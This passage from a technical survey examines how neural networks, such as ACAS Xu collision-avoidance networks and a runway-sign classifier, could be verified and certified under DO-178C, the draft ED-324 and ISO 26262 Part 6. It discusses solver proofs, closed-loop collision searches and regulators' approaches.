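Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could verify networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons, and each ACAS Xu network has 300. Verification is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, called activation patterns. Within a single pattern, the network is a set of linear equations, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether any input breaks a given property.

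Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to consider the combinations separately. It represents each neuron by two variables, *x* for the weighted sum and *y* for the output, and at first allows them to violate the rule y = max(0, x). It then repairs the violations one by one. If the same neuron needs five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, as branch and bound does. It also tightens the bounds on the variables, which often shows that a neuron can be in only one of the two states. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined the states of all the others.

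Suppose an engineer asks whether the trained six-weight network can sound the horn at 500 feet for any descent rate *s* between 800 and 1,200 feet per minute. The first neuron is active throughout this range, but the second is active only below 1,000, so the engineer splits the range there. With *s* in thousands of feet per minute, the output in the lower half is 0.5075 − 0.155·s, which is at most about 0.38. In the upper half it is 0.645·s − 0.2925, which is at most about 0.48. Both are below the threshold of 0.6, so the horn is silent throughout the range.

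Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 held, 4 unresolved | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 held, 35 failed | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close and head-on: not "clear" | 42 | All held | 8 |
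| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | All held | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unresolved | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
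| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 6 |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. Solvers are now far faster, as the 2026 competition showed. The Reluplex proofs also relied on rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

The researchers responded differently to the two kinds of failure. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. In effect, they rejected the requirement. That may have been right, but it shows that someone still has to judge whether the system should have a given property.

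Boniol and colleagues raise the same question about the table. They report that it violates four of the ten properties, including some that Reluplex had proved for networks, and ask whether the table or the properties should count as the truth. The conflict is smaller than it sounds. The table violates properties 5 and 7 only after previous advice that the Reluplex tests of them did not include, and most networks had already failed property 2. The remaining one, property 1, concerns a score, but the representation that Boniol and colleagues checked records only the chosen advice. Still, a network that copied the table perfectly would repeat any mistakes in it.

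### From one answer to a whole encounter

Property 3 applies when all of these conditions hold:

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away;
- its bearing is within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead;
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which means almost directly towards the drone;
- the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster.

Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn. The property held on all 42 networks tested. But the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, the network can satisfy the property and the drone will still be in a near collision.

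What matters is whether earlier advice would have kept the aircraft out of that position. To answer this, an engineer has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the drone's course and the new course changes the network's next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022) did so in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and searched backwards from there:

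1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells according to position, heading, speeds, last advice and whether the aircraft had been closing vertically. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone was following that advice.
3. Round those earlier situations to a grid, run the network on them, and keep the ones in which it would have given that advice.
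4. Repeat the process with whatever remains.

If nothing remains, no encounter can end in that cell. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision. Because of the rounding in step 3, a proof of safety covers only a modified system that rounds its inputs the same way. But the researchers could check each collision by replaying it on the original networks.

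The assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The search still usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks produced collisions too. In one collision, a slow drone began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get clear in time. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. A third took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the drone and its numerical value jumped from −π to π.

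Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than an airliner cruises. They found another collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would have been a poor substitute. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had already objected in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulations cover only a finite number of encounters. In Bak and Tran's comparison, 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none. Even in 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no collision occurred with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

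The collisions show that ten sensible properties can leave dangerous behaviour undetected in a network with only five inputs. They are not evidence against the system standardised in 2020, because these networks came from an early prototype. They also do not show how far the network was to blame, since a slow enough drone might not escape even if it followed the table's advice. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues take the strict view that networks of this kind cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone can verify their safety exhaustively.

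### Storing the network's mistakes

One exhaustive method, called a Safety Net, finds every situation where the network disagrees with the table and stores the table's answer. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation is on the stored list. If it is, the drone follows the table's advice. Otherwise, it follows the network's.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude, which left three inputs. The table's grid divided this space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, verification tools tried to prove that the network would give suitable advice at every point inside it, including the points between table entries. Boxes without a proof went on the stored list. The two network designs they preferred agreed with the table 95.4%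 and 95.8% of the time. Where the table gave different advice at different corners of a box, the network could give any of those pieces of advice, so the proof is less strict where the advice changes.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) based a certification argument for this design on the draft aviation standard for machine learning. They treat the table as the specification, so showing that the network agrees with the table everywhere amounts to exhaustive requirements-based verification.

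Christensen and colleagues applied the method to two simplified open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had created: VCAS (the VerticalCAS system described earlier) and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the table's answer wherever a network was wrong:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
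| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point by construction, but this guarantee doesn't cover the points between them. Christensen and colleagues therefore round each situation to the nearest grid point before consulting either part, so the network never receives an input that they haven't checked. The original systems interpolated between neighbouring entries. HCAS has 41 values for bearing, about 9° apart on average, so rounding can shift an intruder's apparent bearing by 4° or more, which could change the advice near a boundary between advisories. The guarantee covers the choice of advice for the rounded situation, but someone still has to show that the rounding is safe.

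Both versions guarantee agreement with the table, but they don't guarantee that aircraft will stay apart. A closed-loop analysis is still necessary, for the table as much as for the network.

A plain list of the advice would take less storage than the Safety Net for both HCAS and VCAS. With one byte per grid point, in a fixed order, the list would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the list could shrink too, since half a byte is enough to store one of nine possible pieces of advice. They stress that HCAS and VCAS are far smaller than the standardised systems, for which compression matters more.

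Boniol and colleagues compressed the larger ACAS Xu tables without a neural network. They used binary decision diagrams, which work like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions but store identical branches only once. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and the resulting program gives the same advice as the table for every entry. The diagrams do not keep the costs, which ACAS Xu needs to combine when there are several intruders. HCAS and VCAS networks trained only on the best advice also lack the costs.

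So the complete specification that makes a network verifiable may also make the network unnecessary. A network is easier to justify when the original function is too slow to run on board or too large to list.

### Recommended Cruise Level

Recommended Cruise Level, Collins Aerospace's Level D system for suggesting altitudes to pilots, was a function of this kind. A compact network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. If the algorithm is reliable, engineers can run it on the ground to produce correct answers for as many training and test cases as they need, without labelling data by hand.

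The company chose the function partly because little could go wrong, since a pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how an applicant may show compliance in a case the existing rules don't settle. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

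That was the position in September 2025, when Bezzecchi and colleagues presented their work at the European Rotorcraft Forum. An approved issue paper settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but the finished product still needs approval for use in aircraft. The agreement is a precedent for small Level D networks that approximate a known algorithm, but a weak one for networks whose errors could cause an accident or that have no known algorithm to approximate.

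### Which conditions carry over to a camera

| What makes verification possible | Collision avoidance tables | Camera network that detects pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted source gives the right answer for every input | The table | People label a sample, with errors |
| The inputs are few and have a physical meaning | Five numbers, such as distance and speed | 150,528 pixel values |
| A program can tell whether an input is in the domain | Compare each number with its range | No exact test for "light rain" |
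| A computer can cover the whole domain | 449 million entries, or a solver | About 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images |
| The system can store a correction for every known error | Yes, if the list fits in memory | Only for images already tested |
| Equations predict the next input from the last output | Simple equations of flight | Requires a model of the whole scene |

The first condition matters most, because a camera network with only five inputs would still be hard to verify if nobody could say what its output should be. A reference algorithm would help even if a network had too many inputs to cover completely, because testers could check as many random cases as they liked and estimate the error rate without the risk of mislabelled cases.

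A stored list of corrections works for ACAS Xu because the same grid points recur. A car's camera will almost never deliver the same image twice, so a list of misread images would rarely apply. The car would need a monitor that detects new images similar to the misread ones, and the monitors tested on runway images were not reliable enough for that.

Engineers can still use the approach for part of a car or aircraft. The decision to brake, given a pedestrian's distance and the car's speed, has few inputs and could come from a table, a formula or a network checked against one. The camera network that estimates the distance would still be unverified. ACAS Xu has the same limit, since it takes the intruder's position as given. If a drone relied on a camera to find other aircraft, the table would supply the right turn for the position the camera network estimated, even if that estimate was wrong.

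## DO-178C objective by objective

A developer who wants to fly a neural network has to account for each of DO-178C's objectives, whether the network finds pedestrians or copies a collision avoidance table. The standard arranges the objectives in numbered tables, so A-7 #4 means the fourth objective in Table A-7. Table A-2 covers writing the requirements, design and code. Tables A-3, A-4 and A-5 cover checks on the high-level requirements, the design (which includes the low-level requirements) and the code, respectively. Table A-6 covers tests of the executable program, and Table A-7 covers checks on those tests.

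These six tables contain 50 of the 71 objectives for Level A. The other 21 concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet those for a network much as they would for any other program, although large image collections need special care in configuration management.

### Fifty objectives, four verdicts

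The table below sorts the 50 objectives for a frozen camera network whose high-level requirements are written in ordinary language. Here the trained model counts as the low-level requirements, as it does in Dmitriev and colleagues' classification. A-5 #8 and #9 apply only if the developer treats the weights as parameter data instead.

| Verdict | Objectives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Met as usual | A-2 #1–3, #6, #7; A-3 #1, #3, #5–7; A-4 #3, #10, #13; A-5 #1–4, #6, #7; A-6 #3–5; A-7 #8, #9 | They concern written documents, the inference code or the aircraft computer |
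| Met but uninformative | A-4 #4, #5, #11, #12: the design is verifiable and follows the project's standards | A network with random weights would pass |
| | A-5 #5: code traces to low-level requirements | It traces to the model, but the weights trace to nothing above |
| | A-5 #9: verification covers the parameter data | One test uses every weight |
| | A-7 #3: tests cover the high-level requirements | A few images can stand for a whole requirement |
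| | A-7 #5–7: tests cover the code (MC/DC, decisions, statements) | One or two inputs give full coverage |
| Met only under an assumption | A-2 #4: low-level requirements exist | The trained model counts as low-level requirements |
| | A-3 #2, #4: high-level requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable | Human labels settle what words like "pedestrian" mean |
| | A-4 #1, #2, #7–9: the design is accurate, consistent and complies with the high-level requirements | Testing the model can replace reading it |
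| | A-5 #8: parameter data is correct and complete | "Correct" means "as trained" |
| | A-6 #1, #2: the program complies with the high-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs | The test images represent real conditions |
| | A-7 #1, #2: test procedures and results are correct, and discrepancies explained | The labels are right, and a permitted error rate counts as an explanation |
| Cannot be met as written | A-2 #5: report derived low-level requirements to the safety assessors | Nobody can list the decisions that training built in |
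| | A-4 #6: low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | No single weight implements a requirement |
| | A-7 #4: tests cover the low-level requirements | Nobody can say which tests a given weight needs |

Some of these verdicts are stricter than those of Dmitriev and colleagues, who count A-3 #2 and #4 as met by ordinary peer review and A-7 #3 as met by conventional analysis. Peer review can confirm that every requirement has a test. Their 2022 case study used 50 real images, chosen so that at least one covered each requirement, but one image is weak evidence for a requirement that applies to every sign at every airport.

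Under DO-178C, each requirement needs both normal and abnormal test cases, and nobody can say what an abnormal case would be for a single weight. A lenient assessor might still raise A-7 #4 to "uninformative", since processing one image uses every weight.

Classifying the weights as source code would not help, because A-2 #4 and A-5 #5 would then fail.

### What changes with the level

| Verdict | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
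|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met as usual | 8 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Met but uninformative | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Met only under an assumption | 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Cannot be met as written | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total in Tables A-2 to A-7 | 13 | 41 | 48 | 50 |

Adding the 21 objectives from the other tables gives totals of 62 for Level C, 69 for Level B and 71 for Level A. Only 13 of the 21 apply at Level D, which brings its total to 26.

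All three impossible objectives first apply at Level C, as do the low-level requirements. Between Level C and Level A, the standard adds nine more objectives to these tables. Three concern compatibility with the aircraft computer, three concern whether the design and code are verifiable, two require stricter code coverage, and one requires checking instructions that the compiler added. A developer could meet all nine for a network and learn almost nothing new about how it behaves. For conventional software, stricter coverage and more independent checks are much of the reason to trust a Level A program more than a Level C one. Applying Level A instead of Level C to a network therefore adds little of the intended confidence.

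### The runway sign classifier at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues proposed three uses for the same runway sign classifier, which show how the software level affects the number of objectives. In the first, the network identifies the sign in the camera image for the pilot. They assigned this use Level D because the pilot can also see the sign. In the second, at Level C, it warns the crew or brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a "do not enter" sign. In the third, at Level A or B, it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself. Moving from the first use to the second raises the number of objectives in Tables A-2 to A-7 from 13 to 41.

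For Level D, Dmitriev and colleagues set aside two of the 13 objectives, those on parameter data and on keeping software of different levels apart. They also left developing the software architecture, loading the program and checking its compatibility with the aircraft computer out of the case study, because networks raise no special difficulty for these three objectives. They tested on an ordinary PC. They also left out the formal safety assessment, so nobody outside the project examined the derived high-level requirements.

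They treat two of the remaining eight objectives, A-3 #1 and #6, as met automatically. These objectives require the high-level requirements to comply with the system requirements and trace to them, and in this workflow the same document serves as both. Yet the case study has two lists of requirements, one in metres for the system and one in pixels for the network. The purpose of A-3 #1 is to have somebody check whether the network's minimum of 10 pixels is small enough for a sign at the system's limit of 75 metres, which depends on the camera and the size of the sign.

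Ordinary review can still find problems in the requirements without any knowledge of the network's weights. For example, another requirement is that the network's average "precision" be above 95%, but it defines precision as correct detections divided by the number of signs actually present, which is the usual definition of recall. The requirement therefore limits missed signs but not false detections, which only the separate robustness tests, some of which use images without a sign, would catch.

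Neither point overturns the conclusion that a network can meet the Level D objectives. The numbers in the case study were arbitrary, and a real project could correct such mistakes. But that conclusion depends on careful work with the high-level requirements, because Level D requires little else that would catch an error.

### The runway sign classifier at Level C

Level C adds 28 objectives to the 13. In 2023, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 20 of them, plus three from the model-based supplement DO-331 that apply because the researchers test the model instead of reading it. They left out the eight objectives on writing and checking source code, arguing that these raise no problem specific to networks. That is reasonable for most of the eight, but not for A-5 #5, which covers tracing the code.

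| How the 2023 design deals with it | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Directly, by review or by testing the model | 14, including all three from DO-331 |
| By tests on the model instead of the final program | A-6 #3, #4; A-7 #1, #2 |
| By appeal to the two networks and the monitor | A-2 #5; A-4 #6; A-7 #4, #7 |
| Outside the study | A-7 #8 |

In the text of their paper, they count five objectives as justified by the architecture, but their table supports only four. The fifth is evidently A-7 #8, which concerns whether tests cover how software components exchange data and control one another. According to the table, conventional methods could meet this objective, but they did not attempt to meet it in the study. The table also leaves A-4 #6 unmarked at Level C, where DO-178C requires it.

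A-7 #7, on statement coverage, differs from the other three objectives because the developers could have met it with a single image. They chose not to measure coverage because the result would have been meaningless, which is more candid than reporting 100%.

The architectural argument holds only if the two networks and the monitor reduce the risk left by the missing evidence. Requiring the networks to agree blocks many misreadings, but it also makes missed signs more likely, because the system reports nothing if either network misses the sign. If each network missed 5% of signs, the most the requirements allow, and the misses were independent, the system would miss almost 10%. Both networks did better in tests, scoring above 99%. But for a system that brakes the aircraft before it passes a "do not enter" sign, missing the sign is dangerous, and the monitor doesn't protect against that.

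The functional requirements did not change between the Level D and Level C versions, so a camera running at ten frames per second could still miss a visible sign once every two seconds on average and comply. The new data requirements specify images taken from 10 to 16 metres away, but the old system requirements still cover signs up to 75 metres away. The developers required the two networks to run on different kinds of electronic hardware, but neither was put on aircraft hardware in the study.

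The result that Dmitriev and colleagues present as showing that a learned system can attain Level C is better evidence of where the difficulties lie. EASA's rule against lowering a network's level means each network would still have to meet the Level C objectives, including the three it cannot.

They also looked for a counterpart to each objective in EASA's 2023 guidance for machine learning and found none for the four they had justified by architecture. EASA asks for different evidence and had not found another way to show, for example, that low-level requirements trace to high-level ones.

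### Where the aviation gap analyses disagree

Several groups had compared the standards with machine learning before anyone published a table of this kind. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) summarises a project whose members came from aircraft makers, avionics companies, NASA and the FAA. The members reviewed the research literature, drew up a development process for learned components, and studied monitors that could keep such components within safe limits. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is a statement of concerns from a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that assessed whether the standards for software, hardware and whole systems suit a typical machine learning project.

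The French DEEL project's 2021 white paper covered rail and cars as well as aviation. EASA and the company Daedalean started from products. Their 2020 report worked through a system that uses a camera to guide landings, and their second report, by Cima and colleagues, worked through a system that spots other aircraft.

All four efforts found that existing methods alone do not give enough confidence. Redman and colleagues call current guidance "necessary but insufficient", and Cima and colleagues describe the DEEL findings as compatible with their own. The analyses are less useful to a developer who needs to know which objectives fail. Dmitriev and colleagues note that the statement of concerns gives no detail on specific objectives, and that the DEEL paper examines the challenges without proposing solutions.

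Redman and colleagues list implementation and integration among the areas where a developer may be unable to satisfy DO-178C's objectives. Dmitriev and colleagues, however, found no significant difference from conventional software in either area, and the results for the helicopter weight estimator support this finding. Redman and colleagues themselves say elsewhere that existing standards cover the steps that put a trained model on the aircraft. The failures are concentrated in the design and in the checks that depend on it.

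Researchers disagree more sharply about the training data. Redman and colleagues argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. Dmitriev and colleagues treat data sets as high-level requirements, while Paul and colleagues, in the battery study, compared training data to low-level requirements. If the images count as high-level requirements, they need a review for accuracy and consistency even at Level D, but if they count as low-level requirements, they don't need one at that level. Calling the images requirements is a good way to get the labels checked, but it doesn't answer Redman and colleagues' objection, because 552 correctly labelled images don't establish the correct answer for any other image.

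The analyses also differ on redundancy. Redman and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally run the same software on several computers to survive hardware failures, which is acceptable because they trust the software. That strategy may need to change when the software is less trusted, and Redman and colleagues suggest combining a learned component with a conventional monitor and a simpler backup, provided the monitor can detect and stop bad behaviour in time. This suits a network that steers better than one that reads signs, because a program can check a steering command against fixed limits, but a misread sign can still be a valid output. Dmitriev and colleagues used a second network for comparison, which can catch misread signs but may make the same errors.

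EASA and Daedalean put more weight on measuring the trained model. They extended the V-shaped process into a W by adding a second V for the data and the training. In the middle of the W, engineers evaluate the trained model on test data before anyone prepares it for the aircraft computer. At the end, they check that the model still performs as well on that computer and that the project used the data correctly throughout. The process gives the developer a definite point at which to reject a poor network. Redman and colleagues, citing Butler and Finelli, doubt that tests can provide the confidence needed for the most critical functions. The two positions are compatible at Levels C and D, but Redman and colleagues' doubt is decisive at Level A.

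Redman and colleagues also judged formal proofs computationally infeasible for image networks, which was fair in 2020. Solvers have since proved robustness around individual images for a network with 138 million parameters, but these proofs don't meet any of the three missing objectives.

### A standard still in draft

The committee that produced the statement of concerns is now writing ED-324, the planned aviation standard for machine learning. ED-324 follows the W-shaped process and adds a layer between the standard for whole aircraft systems and DO-178C. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, DO-178C stays unchanged and governs the step from trained model to working software. If the final text keeps this division, objectives written for machine learning will cover the network's design, and developers won't have to trace its weights as low-level requirements.

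Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. An older EUROCAE listing gave a target of 31 December 2025. Slides from August 2025 by SAE International and EUROCAE gave a new target of June 2026, after a first ballot had brought in about 1,800 comments. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are not due until June 2027.

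The first issue of the standard will cover frozen networks trained on labelled examples, and only up to Level C. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for Level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for those levels. The slides describe the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

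### EASA and the FAA

EASA, too, will at first accept learned components only at Levels C and D. Its approach is based on "learning assurance", planned activities that give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs as required on new inputs. Under one objective, LM-04, the developer should provide a measurable limit on how much worse the network may perform on data not used to develop it.

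The sign classifier's 150 synthetic test images can provide a simple version of such a limit. If the images were independent and the network misclassified at most one, the developer could be 95% confident that the network's error rate on similar images was below about 3%. The limit would not apply to images from a different simulator or a real camera.

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, that comments closed in March 2026, and that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had worried that ED-324 would arrive too late to support these rules, and the draft's latest target date confirms that concern.

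In June 2026, EASA released the third issue of its concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "Level 3" automation, where a human may be absent during the operation. These AI levels describe how people and machines share the work, and are separate from design assurance levels. EASA did not say in the announcement whether it will lift its exclusion of design assurance Levels A and B.

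The FAA began later and works from individual applications. It prefers to start with low-risk advisory functions, such as Recommended Cruise Level, and to write general guidance afterwards. Where the draft of ED-324 concentrates on process, the FAA wants evidence about the delivered network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA wants applicants to set requirements on and then measure:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones;
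- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- the error to expect in use;
- the statistical confidence in the results;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

This evidence would strengthen the case for A-6 #1 and #2, which concern whether the finished program meets the high-level requirements, and it addresses the network that will fly. But measurements do not replace a list of derived requirements, because they cover only the quantities and conditions that somebody chose to test. Process records help fill part of that gap, for instance by showing that the training images stop at 16 metres. Until the two regulators agree on a method, a company seeking approval in both Europe and the United States may have to prepare both kinds of evidence.

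## ISO 26262 Part 6 method by method

DO-178C mostly states results and lets the developer choose how to reach them. Part 6 of ISO 26262 is more detailed. Its numbered requirements are comparable to DO-178C's objectives, but many come with a table of methods for meeting them, such as "inspection" and "no recursions". A network that can't use one of these methods may therefore still meet the requirement.

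### How far a developer may depart from the tables

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) explains how to read the tables. Entries numbered 1, 2, 3 all apply, but a developer may replace one with a method not in the table after explaining why the replacement meets the requirement. Entries numbered 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives, from which the developer chooses a combination suitable for the ASIL. The developer should prefer the more strongly recommended methods and must justify the choice.

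The standard treats the three measures of structural coverage for a unit as alternatives. At ASIL D it highly recommends MC/DC, but a developer could omit it and justify a different combination. A developer may even depart from a numbered requirement by giving a reason why this is acceptable, but someone must then evaluate that reason under the rules in Part 2.

"Cannot be satisfied as written" therefore means little when it refers to a single method. A developer who can't hold a walk-through of 13,305 weights has not yet broken any rule. It means much more when it refers to the requirement, because any substitute method has to meet that too. Salay and Czarnecki reproduce the requirements on software units, the smallest parts that engineers develop separately, from the 2011 edition. Among other things, the developer must:

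- describe the unit's behaviour and internal design in enough detail for someone to implement it;
- show through traceability that the unit fulfils its safety requirements;
- test that it has the specified functionality, and give confidence that it has no unintended functionality.

Trained networks have the same problems under DO-178C, where EASA also accepts equivalent methods. Part 6 is more flexible about techniques because it lets developers substitute methods, but it is hardly any easier to satisfy where networks fail.

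### Counting the usable techniques

Salay and colleagues assessed the 75 techniques they had counted in the 2011 edition. Of these, 34 apply to software units and 41 to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that programmers would write the architecture and use learning only inside units, and sorted the techniques into three classes:

| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usable unchanged | Boundary-value analysis, error guessing | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
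| | Fault injection | The tester can break connections or change weights at random |
| Usable after adaptation | Walk-through | Reviewers can't follow a network as they follow code |
| Not applicable | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to a variable name |

About 40% of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14, were not applicable, and the share was much the same among the recommended techniques alone. Techniques that work unchanged were more common among the highly recommended ones, but most of these unchanged techniques belonged to the lower ASILs. The standard is therefore least directly usable for the units whose failure would do the most harm. DO-178C has a similar weakness, because most of what it adds between Level C and Level A reveals little about a network.

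The 40% can't be compared with the three impossible objectives out of 50 in DO-178C, because it counts methods, not requirements. It also weights a rule about variable names the same as testing against requirements. The naming rule exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so nothing is lost when it doesn't apply to a network, which has no variable names. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard specify the purpose of each technique and require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead of particular coding rules. This would also help developers who use functional programming languages, since the existing rules assume languages like C. But it would not make a network easier to read, and there is no accepted technique for doing that.

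Salay and colleagues also examined the hazard analysis in Part 3. They wanted the standard's definition of a hazard broadened because it covered only malfunctions. A driver may stop watching the road when the car seems to manage well, which can cause harm without any malfunction. Salay and colleagues saw less need to change the analysis of failures. A bad training set is a new kind of fault, but it causes a wrong output for some input, which is also how most conventional software fails.

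### The 2018 proposal for a revised Part 6

In their longer report, Salay and Czarnecki examine the requirements one at a time, from the start of software development to unit testing. They count 83 methods, and the eight extra ones are evidently the coding guidelines.

They assumed that people could still interpret the model when they found that about half the methods become unusable without a specification. They also calculated the opposite case, a complete specification for a model that nobody can interpret. If highly recommended methods count double, 97% of the testing methods remain usable in that case, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspection and static analysis. A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable model. A method is usable there only if it requires neither, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the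 testing methods remain.

The report amends three existing requirements and adds 12. Under the most important changes, a developer would have to:

- use conventional programming if it can meet the safety requirement acceptably;
- write the strongest partial specification possible, along with requirements on the data;
- choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify anything less readable;
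- show that every feature the model uses is causally related to the answer;
- find out why each test passed or failed.

The first change could keep networks out of functions that don't need them. The last two are about as hard to satisfy as the requirements they supplement. Average brightness is not an acceptable feature for detecting pedestrians, even if it correlates with their presence, but a developer can't remove it without knowing that the network uses it. Tools that highlight the parts of an image that led to one answer don't list every feature the network uses.

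The existing requirement that unit tests demonstrate the specified functionality causes more trouble than most of the missing methods. Salay and Czarnecki take it to mean that every failed test is serious and needs careful assessment at every ASIL. They would accept a very low failure rate only for hardware. If a network is right on 99% of 100,000 test images, somebody has to assess 1,000 failures, and retraining to correct them may cause new ones.

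When a unit can't be made reliable enough, Salay and Czarnecki rely on the architecture around it. In a safety envelope, a conventional program handles the safety-critical part of the task, and the network can only optimise within limits set by that program. They describe this as guaranteeing safety with a zero error rate, which is true only if the conventional program and its sensors are correct. They also have a fallback rule for low-confidence answers, but it isn't triggered if the network misses a pedestrian with high confidence.

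### Verdicts for a learned unit

The 2018 edition brings the checks on a finished unit together in one clause, "Software unit verification". It keeps most of the earlier methods and adds pair programming. In the table below, a learned unit means the weights plus the inference code that runs them. This definition changes some of the Waterloo verdicts, because a rule that is meaningless for the weights may be easy to follow in the inference code.

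| Group | Methods | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design principles | One entry and exit point, initialised variables, no recursion, and seven others | Easy but uninformative | The inference code can follow all ten whatever the weights are |
| Unit verification by reading | Walk-through, inspection, pair programming | Fails for the weights | People can read the inference code, but not the weights |
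| Unit verification by code analysis | Control flow, data flow and static code analysis | Easy but uninformative | The behaviour is not in the code |
| Unit verification by proof | Semi-formal and formal verification, abstract interpretation | Usable for some properties | Somebody has to state the property first |
| Unit verification by testing | Requirements-based test | Usable under an assumption | The labels have to be right |
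| | Interface test, resource usage, fault injection | Usable | None of them needs a definition of a pedestrian |
| | Back-to-back comparison of model and code | Usable | The trained model is the reference for the code |
| Test derivation | Analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values, error guessing | Usable but weaker | One image is poor evidence about others in its class |
| Structural coverage | Statement, branch, MC/DC | Easy but uninformative | One or two inputs can cover all the code |

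Salay and Czarnecki classify back-to-back comparison as not applicable, which is too strict for a network trained on one computer and installed on another. The developers of the helicopter weight estimator used such a comparison to find a configuration that didn't match their trained model.

Borg and colleagues single out inspection and structural coverage as needing special treatment for a neural network, and consider exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable. An assessor will notice that inspection is missing, but may mistake a truthful report of 100% coverage for evidence about the network's behaviour.

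Formal verification has improved most since the Waterloo reports, which could cite only early work on it. Bound propagation, one of the methods behind the robustness proofs in the 2026 competition, is a form of abstract interpretation applied to the weights. For the properties such proofs cover, a developer could reasonably offer them in place of an inspection. No solver can check "detects pedestrians", so the developer has to rely on tests and labels for that requirement.

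### When the software unit disappears

These verdicts assume that the car has a separate unit to verify. An end-to-end network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Salay and colleagues cite one that Bojarski and colleagues trained to steer from sensor data, with no separate components for finding the lane or planning a path.
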